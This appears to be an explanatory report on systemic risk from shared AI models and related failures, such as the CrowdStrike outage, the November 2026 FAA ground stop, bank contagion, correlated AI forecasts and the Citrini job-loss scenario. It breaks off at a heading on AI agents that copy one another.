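A 60% match on test questions also does not mean that a bank and a hospital have a 60% chance of failing together. Every model on a leaderboard answers the same questions, whereas a bank and a hospital mostly ask their models different ones. Their errors would coincide when their models receive similar inputs at the same time, for example during a storm, after a false news report or, for models that trade shares, during a sudden fall in prices.

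The best-documented failure of this kind, which did not involve AI, began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks. The update made Falcon try to read a twenty-first item of data where only twenty existed, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

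This was a common-cause failure, because each machine crashed from its own copy of the update and would have crashed even if every other machine had been switched off. It then caused cascading failures. Delta Air Lines, for example, cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days, largely because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up after the computers were working again.

CrowdStrike would probably have found the fault if it had first installed the update on one ordinary machine. A fault in a shared component can therefore be easy to detect by testing one copy, while the damage it does depends on how many organisations use that component. A bad update to a popular AI model could spread as widely and take longer to detect, because plausible wrong answers are harder to notice than crashed computers.

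### From a router in Arkansas to a nationwide flight stop

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States, and a contractor, L3Harris, operates the network that carries its radar and communications signals. In 2026 L3Harris was replacing copper lines with fibre, and 20-year-old Cisco routers with equipment from Juniper, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise company. Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that about 3,700 lines had already been switched to fibre. On Friday 13 November, another of these routine replacements led the FAA to stop departures nationwide.

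FAA head Bryan Bedford explained the cause to a House committee on 1 December. The following sequence combines the government's earlier statements with his testimony, as reported in Newsday's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) and Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel to a standstill*.

1. On 21 October technicians tried to install a new device at a radio communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed.
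2. On 13 November a technician came back and again had trouble configuring the device. The fibre line he was connecting it to had a fault, which he didn't know about. In Bedford's words, he "ultimately forced it through".
3. The resulting configuration set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line. The rate was about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to TechSpot's *Two routers that couldn't work together disrupted 18,000 US flights* (2026). A device that has to answer so many requests may have no capacity left for legitimate traffic.
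4. The flood spread through the network and overwhelmed older equipment. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the new routers stayed up while the old Cisco machines became unreliable, as Burke (2026) reports in *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*.
5. Radar and communications signals began to come and go at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* page puts the start of the problem at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time.
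6. The FAA halted departures as a precaution, for about four hours. Delays and cancellations went on for three days.

Sources differ on how many flights were affected. Gulf News reports more than 16,000 cancellations and Burke nearly 10,000, perhaps because they cover different periods. TechSpot reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights, which may include delays, and 1.5 million affected passengers.

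The cascade passed from machine to machine through the fifth step. The sixth step was a decision by people who no longer trusted their radar and radio links, which makes it a logical dependency in the classification of Rinaldi and his co-authors. Without that decision, there would have been far fewer cancellations but a much greater risk of a collision.

The backup lines gave little protection. Controllers reported trouble on both primary and backup lines, and the flood had started on a backup copper line. Treating the two sets of lines as independent would have been the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of Eastwater's mains and generator.

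According to Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*, the network stabilized after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Newsday reports that a router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had also malfunctioned. The Texas equipment may have been reacting to the flood of traffic from Arkansas, which would make it a link in the cascade, or it may have malfunctioned independently because it had the same settings, which would mean the two sites shared a common cause.

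The organisations involved describe the failure differently. Bedford blamed the installation and configuration, not the device. He also spoke of a "design flaw" that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until three elements coincided. Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that L3Harris had not monitored the network adequately during the upgrade, and that the FAA's monitoring also needed to improve.

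L3Harris attributes the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, which the recent change from copper to fibre made worse. It says it has done similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, disputes that his company's product was a router. In an interview for Burke's *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’* (2026), he described it as a simple bridge between old circuits and modern networks. He said it had operated as L3Harris configured it, with multicasting switched on. That feature sends the same message to many recipients at once, and he said this job didn't need it.

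These accounts conflict more about responsibility than about the mechanism. The flood may have required a faulty line, an unnecessary setting and old equipment that couldn't handle the traffic. That would explain why 68 similar devices had been installed without trouble, and why the new device might well have passed a bench test. CrowdStrike's bug, by contrast, would have shown up on almost any machine.

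The accounts conflict over the repair. L3Harris says it has asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change, HPE says it is not the manufacturer in question, and Cisco has not commented. Meanwhile, the FAA has switched off a function on more than 60 of the Juniper devices and paused further installations. By 2 December, Airways had found no announcement that installations had resumed.

Neither the FAA's root-cause finding, as Bedford presented it, nor the contractor's or the manufacturer's account names AI as a cause.

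### The outages blamed on rushed patches

Many people nevertheless connected the flight stop with AI, because several other systems failed within about a week of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, lists a Microsoft 365 outage that cut off email for millions of people, problems for Chase bank customers, a failure of the National Security Agency's (NSA) classified network, and outages of Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, includes the flight stop in a similar list and says suspicions about AI appear warranted. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, call the failures the first true wave of AI's unintended consequences, though they class the flight stop as a result of updates to old systems.

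The more specific claim is that AI has caused outages at banks and the NSA without making any error, by finding real security flaws that people then rushed to fix. AI models find flaws in software much faster than people used to. Banks and agencies know that attackers have similar models, so they hurry to install patches, the updates that close the flaws, and test each one less than they normally would. Some patches change a component that other programs need, which can make those programs fail.

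The number of patches has grown. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc. The November update fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

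These figures show the pressure on the people who install patches, but the evidence that a patch brought down a particular bank is mostly second-hand. Three people familiar with private talks told *The Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had blamed patching for the outages when speaking to members of Congress. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that botched patching was linked to the NSA and bank outages. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said more generally that companies' patching was at times causing "short-term disruption". Several of the outside experts who also blame patching run companies that sell security or IT products.

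The case is even weaker for Microsoft's own outage. Warner's spokesperson named the NSA and the banks. The patch counts cover flaws that Microsoft fixed in its software, but they don't show that a fix took down its email service.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that nothing so far indicated the outages were related. His statement is compatible with the patching claim. Two banks hurrying to patch could each break their own systems in the same week, with no attacker involved and no failure spreading between them, so the outages would be related only through the shared pressure to patch. If both banks had installed the same defective patch, the case would resemble CrowdStrike's. Their engineers could distinguish these possibilities by checking which patches they installed shortly before each failure and whether removing them restored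 service.

People who accept that patches caused outages disagree about what the outages mean. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, calls them a failure of implementation, because the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers them a necessary phase that will pass as the worst flaws disappear. He compares the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is better than letting it collapse.

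Whether rapid patching is worth the risk depends on the flaw. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, quoted in The Straits Times, said attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, or 1.4%. This suggests that most patches could wait for proper testing, although the figure excludes undetected attacks, and some flaws may have escaped attack only because people patched them quickly.

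### How often failures cross from one sector to another

Striking cases like these don't show how common cascades are. Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2009) tried to find out in *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe*, using a database of news reports on about 1,750 infrastructure failures. Nearly three in ten of the failures resulted from an earlier infrastructure failure. Energy started the most cascades, followed by telecoms, and few cascades went beyond a second step. Two infrastructures very rarely made each other's failures worse.

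Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011) drew a similar conclusion from media reports in *The state and the threat of cascading failure across critical infrastructures*. Cascades were fairly common, but started in a small number of sectors and seldom spread widely. Buldyrev and colleagues modelled two coupled networks in which damage passes back and forth until both collapse. Their model is therefore a poor description of the typical incident, but it may still describe a rare catastrophe, which a sample of a few thousand ordinary failures could easily miss.

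News reports also give a biased sample. Journalists notice when a power cut stops trains, but they are less likely to learn that two failed services used the same software library. Both studies predate today's reliance on cloud computing and AI. An updated count could show whether cloud and AI suppliers have joined energy and telecoms as common starting points for cascades.

The flight stop of November 2026 followed the older pattern, in which a failure in one sector spreads to another. A telecoms failure disrupted transport at great cost, and the known damage did not spread much further. In the CrowdStrike outage, airlines, hospitals and banks failed at the same time, and none of them was the origin. Dependence on a shared AI model would produce failures like the CrowdStrike outage, and counting cascades from one sector to the next would tend to understate them.

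### Keeping a failure local

Pendleton and colleagues argue that operators and governments should build in safeguards now, while investment in AI is high and before the models become too embedded to change easily. They want to apply established practices for making new technology safe in critical systems, and address their proposals to federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental organizations.

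Thapa and colleagues give an engineering version of this idea, which they call bounded deployment. The operator limits what an AI system may do, which other systems it can reach and how much damage a wrong action could cause. It does this with narrow permissions, barriers between systems, a quick way to undo changes and human approval for risky actions. Thapa and colleagues also recommend mapping dependencies and keeping a fallback procedure that works without the AI.

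A barrier can stop a cascade, as when L3Harris blocked traffic from two sites and the network recovered, but it doesn't help organisations that have all installed the same bad update. To limit that kind of failure, a supplier can release updates to a few customers first, as CrowdStrike promised to do after its outage, and customers can keep an older version or a different product as a backup. A second AI model is a weaker backup than it appears if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

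Human approval has limits too. The technician in charge at El Dorado pressed ahead with the installation without knowing that the line was faulty, and staff at the banks presumably approved their patches. An approval step helps only if the person has time to refuse and can see what else the change will affect.

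## Economic pathways: finance, supply chains, jobs and spending

Unlike a power cut, economic trouble can spread even when no service has stopped. A business whose equipment all still works can harm other businesses by paying its debts late, ordering less or dismissing staff. Those businesses may share no cable, software or building with it.

### Defaults that pass between lenders

Banks lend to one another, so what each can pay depends on what it receives from the others. In *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, Eisenberg and Noe (2001) showed how to calculate all these payments at once. Their solution, called a clearing payment vector, is a set of payments that follows three rules: no bank pays out more than it has, shareholders get nothing until the bank has paid its debts in full, and a bank that can't pay in full pays every creditor the same share of what it owes them. They proved that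 such a vector always exists and is unique under mild conditions.

Suppose Eastwater's bank, A, deals with two others, B and C. Each of the three has lent 65 to households and businesses and 40 to another bank. Each owes 60 to its depositors and 40 to another bank. A owes B, B owes C, and C owes A. Each bank therefore has assets of 105 and debts of 100. The remaining 5 is its capital, which belongs to its shareholders and cushions it against losses.

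Some of A's borrowers now default, and A loses 25. It has 80 left to pay debts of 100, so its creditors get 80% of what they are owed. B receives 32 from A instead of 40. That leaves B with 97, so it defaults too, although its own borrowers have all paid. C receives 97% of the 40 that B owes it. That leaves C with 103.8, which is enough to pay everyone, and the defaults stop.

The losses still add up to 25. A's shareholders lose 5 and its depositors 12, B's shareholders lose 5 and its depositors 1.8, and C's shareholders lose 1.2. In this simple model, contagion spreads losses without adding to them. Real bankruptcies increase the losses through legal fees, delays and hurried sales. The order of payment also affects who bears the losses. If A had to pay its depositors first, as many countries require, B would receive only 20.

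Now suppose each bank borrows 20 from each of the other two instead of 40 from one. When A loses 25, B and C lose 4 each, which their capital covers. When A loses 45, B and C lose 8 each and both default. They then pay A less, so A pays them less, and this repeats until payments settle at 58% of A's debts and 96% of B's and C's.

| A's initial loss | Each bank borrows from one other | Each bank borrows from both others |
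|---|---|---|
| 25 | A and B default | Only A defaults |
| 45 | A and B default | All three default |

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi showed in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015) that dense links make a financial network safer when shocks are small, because many lenders share each loss. Once a shock is large enough, the same links spread it to banks that would otherwise have survived.

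### Forced sales

A loss can also spread between investors who have never lent each other anything, if they own the same assets. Suppose a fund holds shares worth 100 and has borrowed 90, and its lender allows it to borrow up to nine times its capital. If share prices fall by 1%, the fund's capital drops from 10 to 9, so it may owe only 81. To repay the difference, it has to sell shares worth 9, about 9% of its holdings.

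Those sales lower the price for everyone who owns the shares. If the price drops by another 0.5%, the next round of sales is about half as large, and the total fall comes to about 2%. If each 1% fall forces sales that lower the price by more than another 1%, the rounds grow until somebody without debts starts buying. The ratio of each fall to the one before it is the propagation factor of the branching model, and it depends on how much investors have borrowed and how many of them hold the same assets.

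The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) describes a mild cascade. Hedge funds that borrow heavily pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets. Market intelligence suggests that these funds contributed to a rise in French bond yields, and so a fall in bond prices, when they reduced their debt. The effects on other markets were limited.

### AI traders that copy and AI traders that coincide

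Regulators worry that AI will make more investors buy and sell at the same moment. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, published advice on tracking the use of AI in finance. It included a case study of financial firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers, which covered how critical each supplier is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a firm could switch. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the board's view that supplier dependencies and market correlations are "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because data are scarce.

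In 2026 the board proposed 12 practices for firms, which RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* describes. The last two deal with cyber, technology and supplier risks. The practices, since finalised, should help each firm that follows them, but a bank can vet its AI supplier thoroughly and still choose the same one as all its rivals. In an August 2026 letter to G20 finance ministers, the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, emphasised AI's effect on cyber risk. He asked authorities to support the safe and responsible release of AI models, and asked financial institutions to make sure that they can recover from disruption and that their critical suppliers are resilient.

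Experiments on whether AI traders herd seem at first to conflict. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports one by Hansen and Lee (2025), who gave language models a test that researchers had earlier run on finance professionals. Each participant gets a private clue about an asset's value and can act on it or follow the crowd. The models acted on their own clue 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Information cascades, in which participants ignore their own clues and copy others, accounted for up to 9% of the models' decisions and roughly 20% of the professionals'.

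But traders can make the same mistake without copying one another. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced the trading programs in a simulated market with language models and looked at trades that did not move the price towards the asset's true value. Such trades tend to cancel out when they are independent, but the models' trades were correlated, and more so in more capable models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, *n* forecasters are equivalent to *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones, so the finding corresponds to a ρ of about 0.68.

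Hansen and Lee measured copying, which can start a cascade. The other two results concern shared errors, which can cause many failures at once without one triggering another. Traders in a market full of AIs could therefore herd less than today's traders and still move together when they all misread the same report.

Reassuringly, prices in the simulated market came closer to the true value as more language models took part, whichever family of models the researchers used. The models' errors could still be correlated if they were usually small. But financial stability depends on the rare days when errors are large, and average accuracy is of little use in predicting what happens then.

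AI traders also adapt to other traders and to analysts. *Machine Spirits* (2026) recreated a well-known laboratory market with six traders and fifty rounds. The most advanced models at first traded on the asset's underlying value but switched to following the trend when they traded with trend-followers. An experiment in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found that models copy analysts' ratings when their instructions include them. Testing a model by itself could miss both behaviors.

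No study in that survey applied the standard measures of herding to AI agents in live markets. The theory of systemic risk in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* assumes that the agents rely more on the crowd in a crisis, but according to the paper, nobody has yet tested this.

### Supply chains

A business also depends on its suppliers and customers. Economists trace these dependencies with an input-output model, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. In the model, each industry sells some of its output to other industries and the rest to final buyers such as households.

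Suppose Eastwater's region has a power industry and factories. Each unit of power takes 0.1 units of power and 0.2 units of factory goods to make. Each unit of factory goods takes 0.3 units of power and 0.4 units of factory goods. Final buyers want 48 units of power and 96 of factory goods. If *x*₁ is the total output of power and *x*₂ that of the factories, then

*x*₁ = 0.1*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 48

*x*₂ = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂ + 96

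For any number of industries, this is *x* = *Ax* + *f*, where *x* lists the outputs, *f* lists the final demands, and the matrix *A* holds the input requirements. Moving *Ax* to the left gives (*I* − *A*)*x* = *f*, where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of 1. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of (*I* − *A*) gives *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*. The inverse contains the total output that each unit of final demand requires, directly and through suppliers.

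| | For each unit of power that final buyers want | For each unit of factory goods that final buyers want |
|---|---|---|
| Power output | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Factory output | 0.417 | 1.875 |

The region therefore produces 120 units of power and 200 of factory goods. If final buyers halve their purchases of factory goods, from 96 to 48, factory output drops by 48 × 1.875 = 90 and power output by 48 × 0.625 = 30, even though households use as much power as before.

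The inverse equals *I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, so output falls in rounds, as in the branching model. The factories first make 48 fewer units. They then need 14.4 fewer units of power and 19.2 fewer units of their own goods, and so on. The rounds shrink because the largest eigenvalue of *A* is about 0.54, which is below 1.

Total output falls by 120 units, but this counts the same goods several times as they pass between industries. If one unit of either product sells for one unit of money, wages and profits fall by 48, the same as the drop in final demand. The calculation is useful because it shows which industries bear the loss. The power industry loses 21 of the 48, though an analyst looking only at sales to households would have thought it safe.

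The model assumes that businesses can't change the mix of inputs they use, so it predicts the effects of shortages poorly. If a fault cuts power output by 12 units to 108 and households keep their 48, factory output in the model falls by 36 units, from 200 to 164. A factory with its own generator or another supplier would lose much less. Where no substitute exists, even a very cheap part can stop production. In 2021 carmakers halted assembly lines because they lacked chips that cost a tiny fraction of the price of a car.

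Inventories can also absorb a disruption or amplify it. A factory with a month's stock of parts can keep running when its supplier closes for two weeks. But stocks can amplify a fall in demand. Suppose a shop sells 100 items a week and keeps two weeks' stock. If sales drop to 90, it needs a stock of 180 instead of 200, so it orders only 70 that week. A 10% fall in sales has become a 30% fall in orders, and the shop's supplier may react in the same way. If many firms used the same AI model to plan their orders, they might all cut back in the same week, though this is conjecture.

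### From lost jobs to bad loans

Wages link businesses too, because one company's staff are other companies' customers. On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini (2026) published an essay with Alap Shah that traces how this link could lead to a financial crisis. It is written as a memo from June 2028. The preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Its invented events form the following loop.

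1. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. One company's annual budget goes from $100 million for staff and $5 million for AI to $70 million and $20 million.
2. The workers take worse-paid jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and newcomers like her push down wages there.
3. Spending falls, after a few quarters in which savings hide the problem. The top tenth of earners account for over half of US consumer spending, so a 2% drop in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3–4%.
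4. Borrowers default. Software companies fail first, because they charge per user and their customers now have fewer users. Their lenders are private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system with money that comes partly from life insurers. Regulators then require the insurers to hold more capital, which pushes them to sell assets in a falling market.
5. Companies with weak sales protect their profits by replacing more workers, and the loop starts again.

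By June 2028 unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak. House prices are falling in cities with many technology workers, and investors have begun to doubt the $13 trillion of US home loans, although most borrowers are still paying.

The essay affected real markets. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that the week's dip in share prices may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Fears about AI had already caused several sell-offs over the previous year, so it is hard to know how much the essay contributed. The dip is also not evidence that the scenario is right.

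Economic theory supports part of the loop. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that can all see demand falling and automate anyway. Suppose ten companies share a market equally, and one of them replaces a worker paid 50 with AI that costs 30. The worker spends 30 less, so each company loses 3 in sales. The company that automated saves 20 and ends up 17 better off if its other costs stay the same, but the ten companies together lose 30 in sales. The paper finds that a tax on each automated task, equal to the harm done to other companies, would correct this, but a tax on capital income would not.

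Citrini describes the loop as having "no natural brake", which in the branching model means a propagation factor of at least 1. Suppose companies cut pay by $100. Workers replace $50 of it with other income and spend $40 less, and companies respond to the lost sales by cutting another $20 of pay. With these invented figures, the factor is 0.2 and the cuts eventually total only $125. But in the essay, AI also improves every quarter, which prompts new cuts regardless of demand. Unemployment could therefore keep rising even if the feedback were weak.

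#### The economists' replies

Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities disputes the pace of job losses. In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), he argues that a lasting slump in demand would require much faster adoption of AI, almost complete replacement of labour, no response from government, very little new investment and no limit on computing power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that software job postings were up 11% on a year earlier. This is some evidence against a scenario in which software is affected first, though it covers only one occupation at one time.

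Other critics dispute the fall in incomes. In *Good Things Are Good*, the commentator Josh Barro points out that with 10.2% unemployment most people still have jobs, and that a couple who both work as nurses would gain from cheaper services. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, faults the essay for ignoring what happens to prices and demand when AI makes those services cheaper. These are good reasons to expect total spending to fall by less than Citrini imagines. They are less reassuring about loans, because a dismissed manager's fixed mortgage payment stays the same when services such as tax advice become cheaper.

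Flight also objects that output cannot boom while demand collapses. By definition, when output rises in the national accounts, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. But spending on data centres could grow by more than household spending shrinks. Output would then rise, and the households with less money could still default.

The essay itself raises an objection to its account of defaults. Investors in private credit funds commit their money for seven to ten years, so they cannot all withdraw it in a panic. The essay's crisis spreads only because life insurers own so many of the loans and regulators tighten the rules at a bad moment. As with banks A, B and C, much depends on how much capital the owners of the loans have, which the essay doesn't calculate.

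The sharpest disagreement is over whether governments could stop the loop. Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, argues that AI probably won't crash the economy and that policymakers know what to do if it does. In *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a LessWrong discussion named after the essay, a reader quotes Alex Armlovich's view that weak consumption alongside growing production would just be a failure of monetary and fiscal policy. Citrini's essay had already argued that cheap credit wouldn't make human work valuable again. Even if so, spending can recover if governments send households money.

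Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, take a position between the two sides. In their model, AI raises what the economy can produce but shifts income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn, and this can cause a slump. A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates. But it faces a worse choice between inflation and unemployment than usual, and it may be unable to cut rates enough because they can't go far below zero. Governments would then have to act, and in Citrini's story they are still arguing in 2028. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examine how different mixtures of faster productivity growth, job losses and inequality would affect US federal debt, and stress how uncertain the size and timing of these changes are.

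#### The employment evidence

The loop begins with job losses, so employment data offer an early test. Studies from the second half of 2026 give mixed results. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not noticeably dropped.

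Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

Citrini's loop requires established professionals with high salaries and large mortgages to lose their jobs. The gap among young workers in the United States and France is a different kind of job loss, even if AI explains all of it. People aged 23 spend less, and few have a mortgage. A company that stops hiring also doesn't reduce the income of its current staff. The data therefore don't show the loop starting, but they don't rule out that employers will cut hiring first and dismiss experienced staff later.

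### The debts behind AI investment

Citrini's crisis happens because AI works extremely well, but a crisis could also happen if AI earns less than investors expect, because companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres. The Bank of England estimates that bonds issued for AI by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Together with chipmakers and data-centre operators, hyperscalers are borrowing more than the British government.

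The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that the figure includes leases, promised purchases, guarantees and backup loans as well as existing debt. It is not a forecast of losses. A guarantor pays nothing while the company it covers is doing well, but has to pay if that company fails. This is likely to happen when AI revenues have fallen short across the industry and the guarantor is short of money too.

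The Bank's report calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. The chipmaker's sales then depend partly on its own investment, and if the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both the investment and the customer. The financing is opaque because much of the borrowing goes through separate legal entities and does not appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. An outsider trying to repeat the calculation for banks A, B and C would not know who owes what to whom.

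AI investment can strain other borrowers even if every AI company pays its debts. The Bank thinks the demand for money to fund this investment may be helping to push up interest rates around the world. Higher rates leave some households with less to spare and make government debt more expensive, so both would have smaller reserves in a later shock.

In the week before the report appeared, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, and prices then partly recovered. Some hedge funds amplified the moves by reducing their debts, but the effects on other markets were limited. The Bank warns that in a more severe shock, investors who lose money on shares might also have to sell government bonds, and those sales would affect investors who own no AI shares.

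## Information pathways: false signals, copied beliefs and lost trust

An investor who sells because others are selling treats their behaviour as evidence. This is often sensible, since the others may know something the investor doesn't. But if most of them were copying too, a large crowd may be acting on very little evidence. A mistake by the first few people can then disrupt a bank, a market or a railway that was working normally.

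### How a rational crowd goes wrong

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the standard model of this problem. An information cascade occurs when people who have seen others' earlier choices do best to follow them, whatever their own evidence suggests. The model explains why a rational person would copy others, whereas Watts's threshold model assumes that people join in once enough of their neighbours have.

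Suppose Eastwater's bank is equally likely to be sound or about to fail. Customers decide one at a time whether to withdraw their savings. Each has a private clue, such as a remark by a bank employee, which is right 70% of the time and independent of the other clues. Customers can see what earlier customers did but not their clues. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they go by their own clue.

1. Ada goes first and follows her clue, so everyone can work out what it was.
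2. If Ben's clue agrees with Ada's, he does the same as her. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he follows his own clue. Either way, his choice reveals his clue.
3. If Ada and Ben both withdraw, Cleo knows of two bad clues. Even if hers is good, the bad ones outnumber it, so she withdraws. Her choice reveals nothing about her clue, which leaves the next customer in the same position, and so on down the queue.
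4. If Ada and Ben choose differently, their clues cancel out and Cleo starts again as Ada did.

The first two clues are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If they disagree, the process starts again. The crowd therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5%.

| How customers decide | Chance of the wrong answer |
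|---|---|
| Each uses only their own clue | 30% |
| Each sees earlier choices and breaks ties by tossing a coin | 24.7% |
| Each sees earlier choices and breaks ties by their own clue | 15.5% |
| 21 customers pool their clues and go with the majority | 2.6% |

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula behind the coin-toss figure. That figure is worse because Ben may have matched Ada's choice only by tossing a coin.

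Copying helps later customers, but it wastes most of what the town knows. A queue of a thousand people may be no better evidence than two matching clues. This also makes the queue fragile. If the town learns of one clue that the bank is sound, even one no more reliable than anybody's own, the next customer whose own clue favors the bank will stay out of the queue. Real bank runs are harder to stop because withdrawals can bring down a sound bank, so even customers who know it is sound may rush to get their money first.

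### When everyone asks the same adviser

A well-informed adviser can make a crowd less accurate. Suppose an AI model tells everyone in Eastwater whether the bank is sound, and it is right 80% of the time. Each customer's own clue is right only 70% of the time, so they all do better to follow the model, and their choices no longer reveal their clues. The whole town is now wrong 20% of the time, whereas later customers were wrong 15.5% of the time without the model. The model would help those later customers only if it were right more than 84.5% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that the same thing happens when the first person to choose is known to be slightly better informed than the rest.

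Consulting several models adds little if they share their mistakes, as the ten AI forecasters in the prediction market did. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in typical human crowds. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The measure probably overstates how much the models share mistaken beliefs, because forecasters who are merely unsure also have correlated errors. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

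A multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) avoids this problem. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions.

How often AI advisers disagree can indicate whether they make the same mistakes. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that if twenty independent advisers were each right 90% of the time, at least two would disagree with the rest on about 61% of questions. If advisers with that accuracy rarely disagree, they are either answering easy questions or making the same mistakes.

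When AI models make similar judgements, they can harm people who never consult one. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were random and independent. Some of the agreement between models may be justified, since a few applicants may suit none of the jobs.

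People also make the same mistakes as each other without AI, and an accurate model can remove some of them. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), unaided participants were right 67.8% of the time. Majority voting raised this to only 70.5%, but would have raised it to 75.6% if their errors had been independent. AI help during the task made individuals more accurate and nearly halved the measure of their shared errors.

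There is also no good evidence yet that skilled forecasters have adopted the models' errors. Spiro studied 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than expected if forecasters were just getting closer to the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers.

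#### AI agents that copy one another

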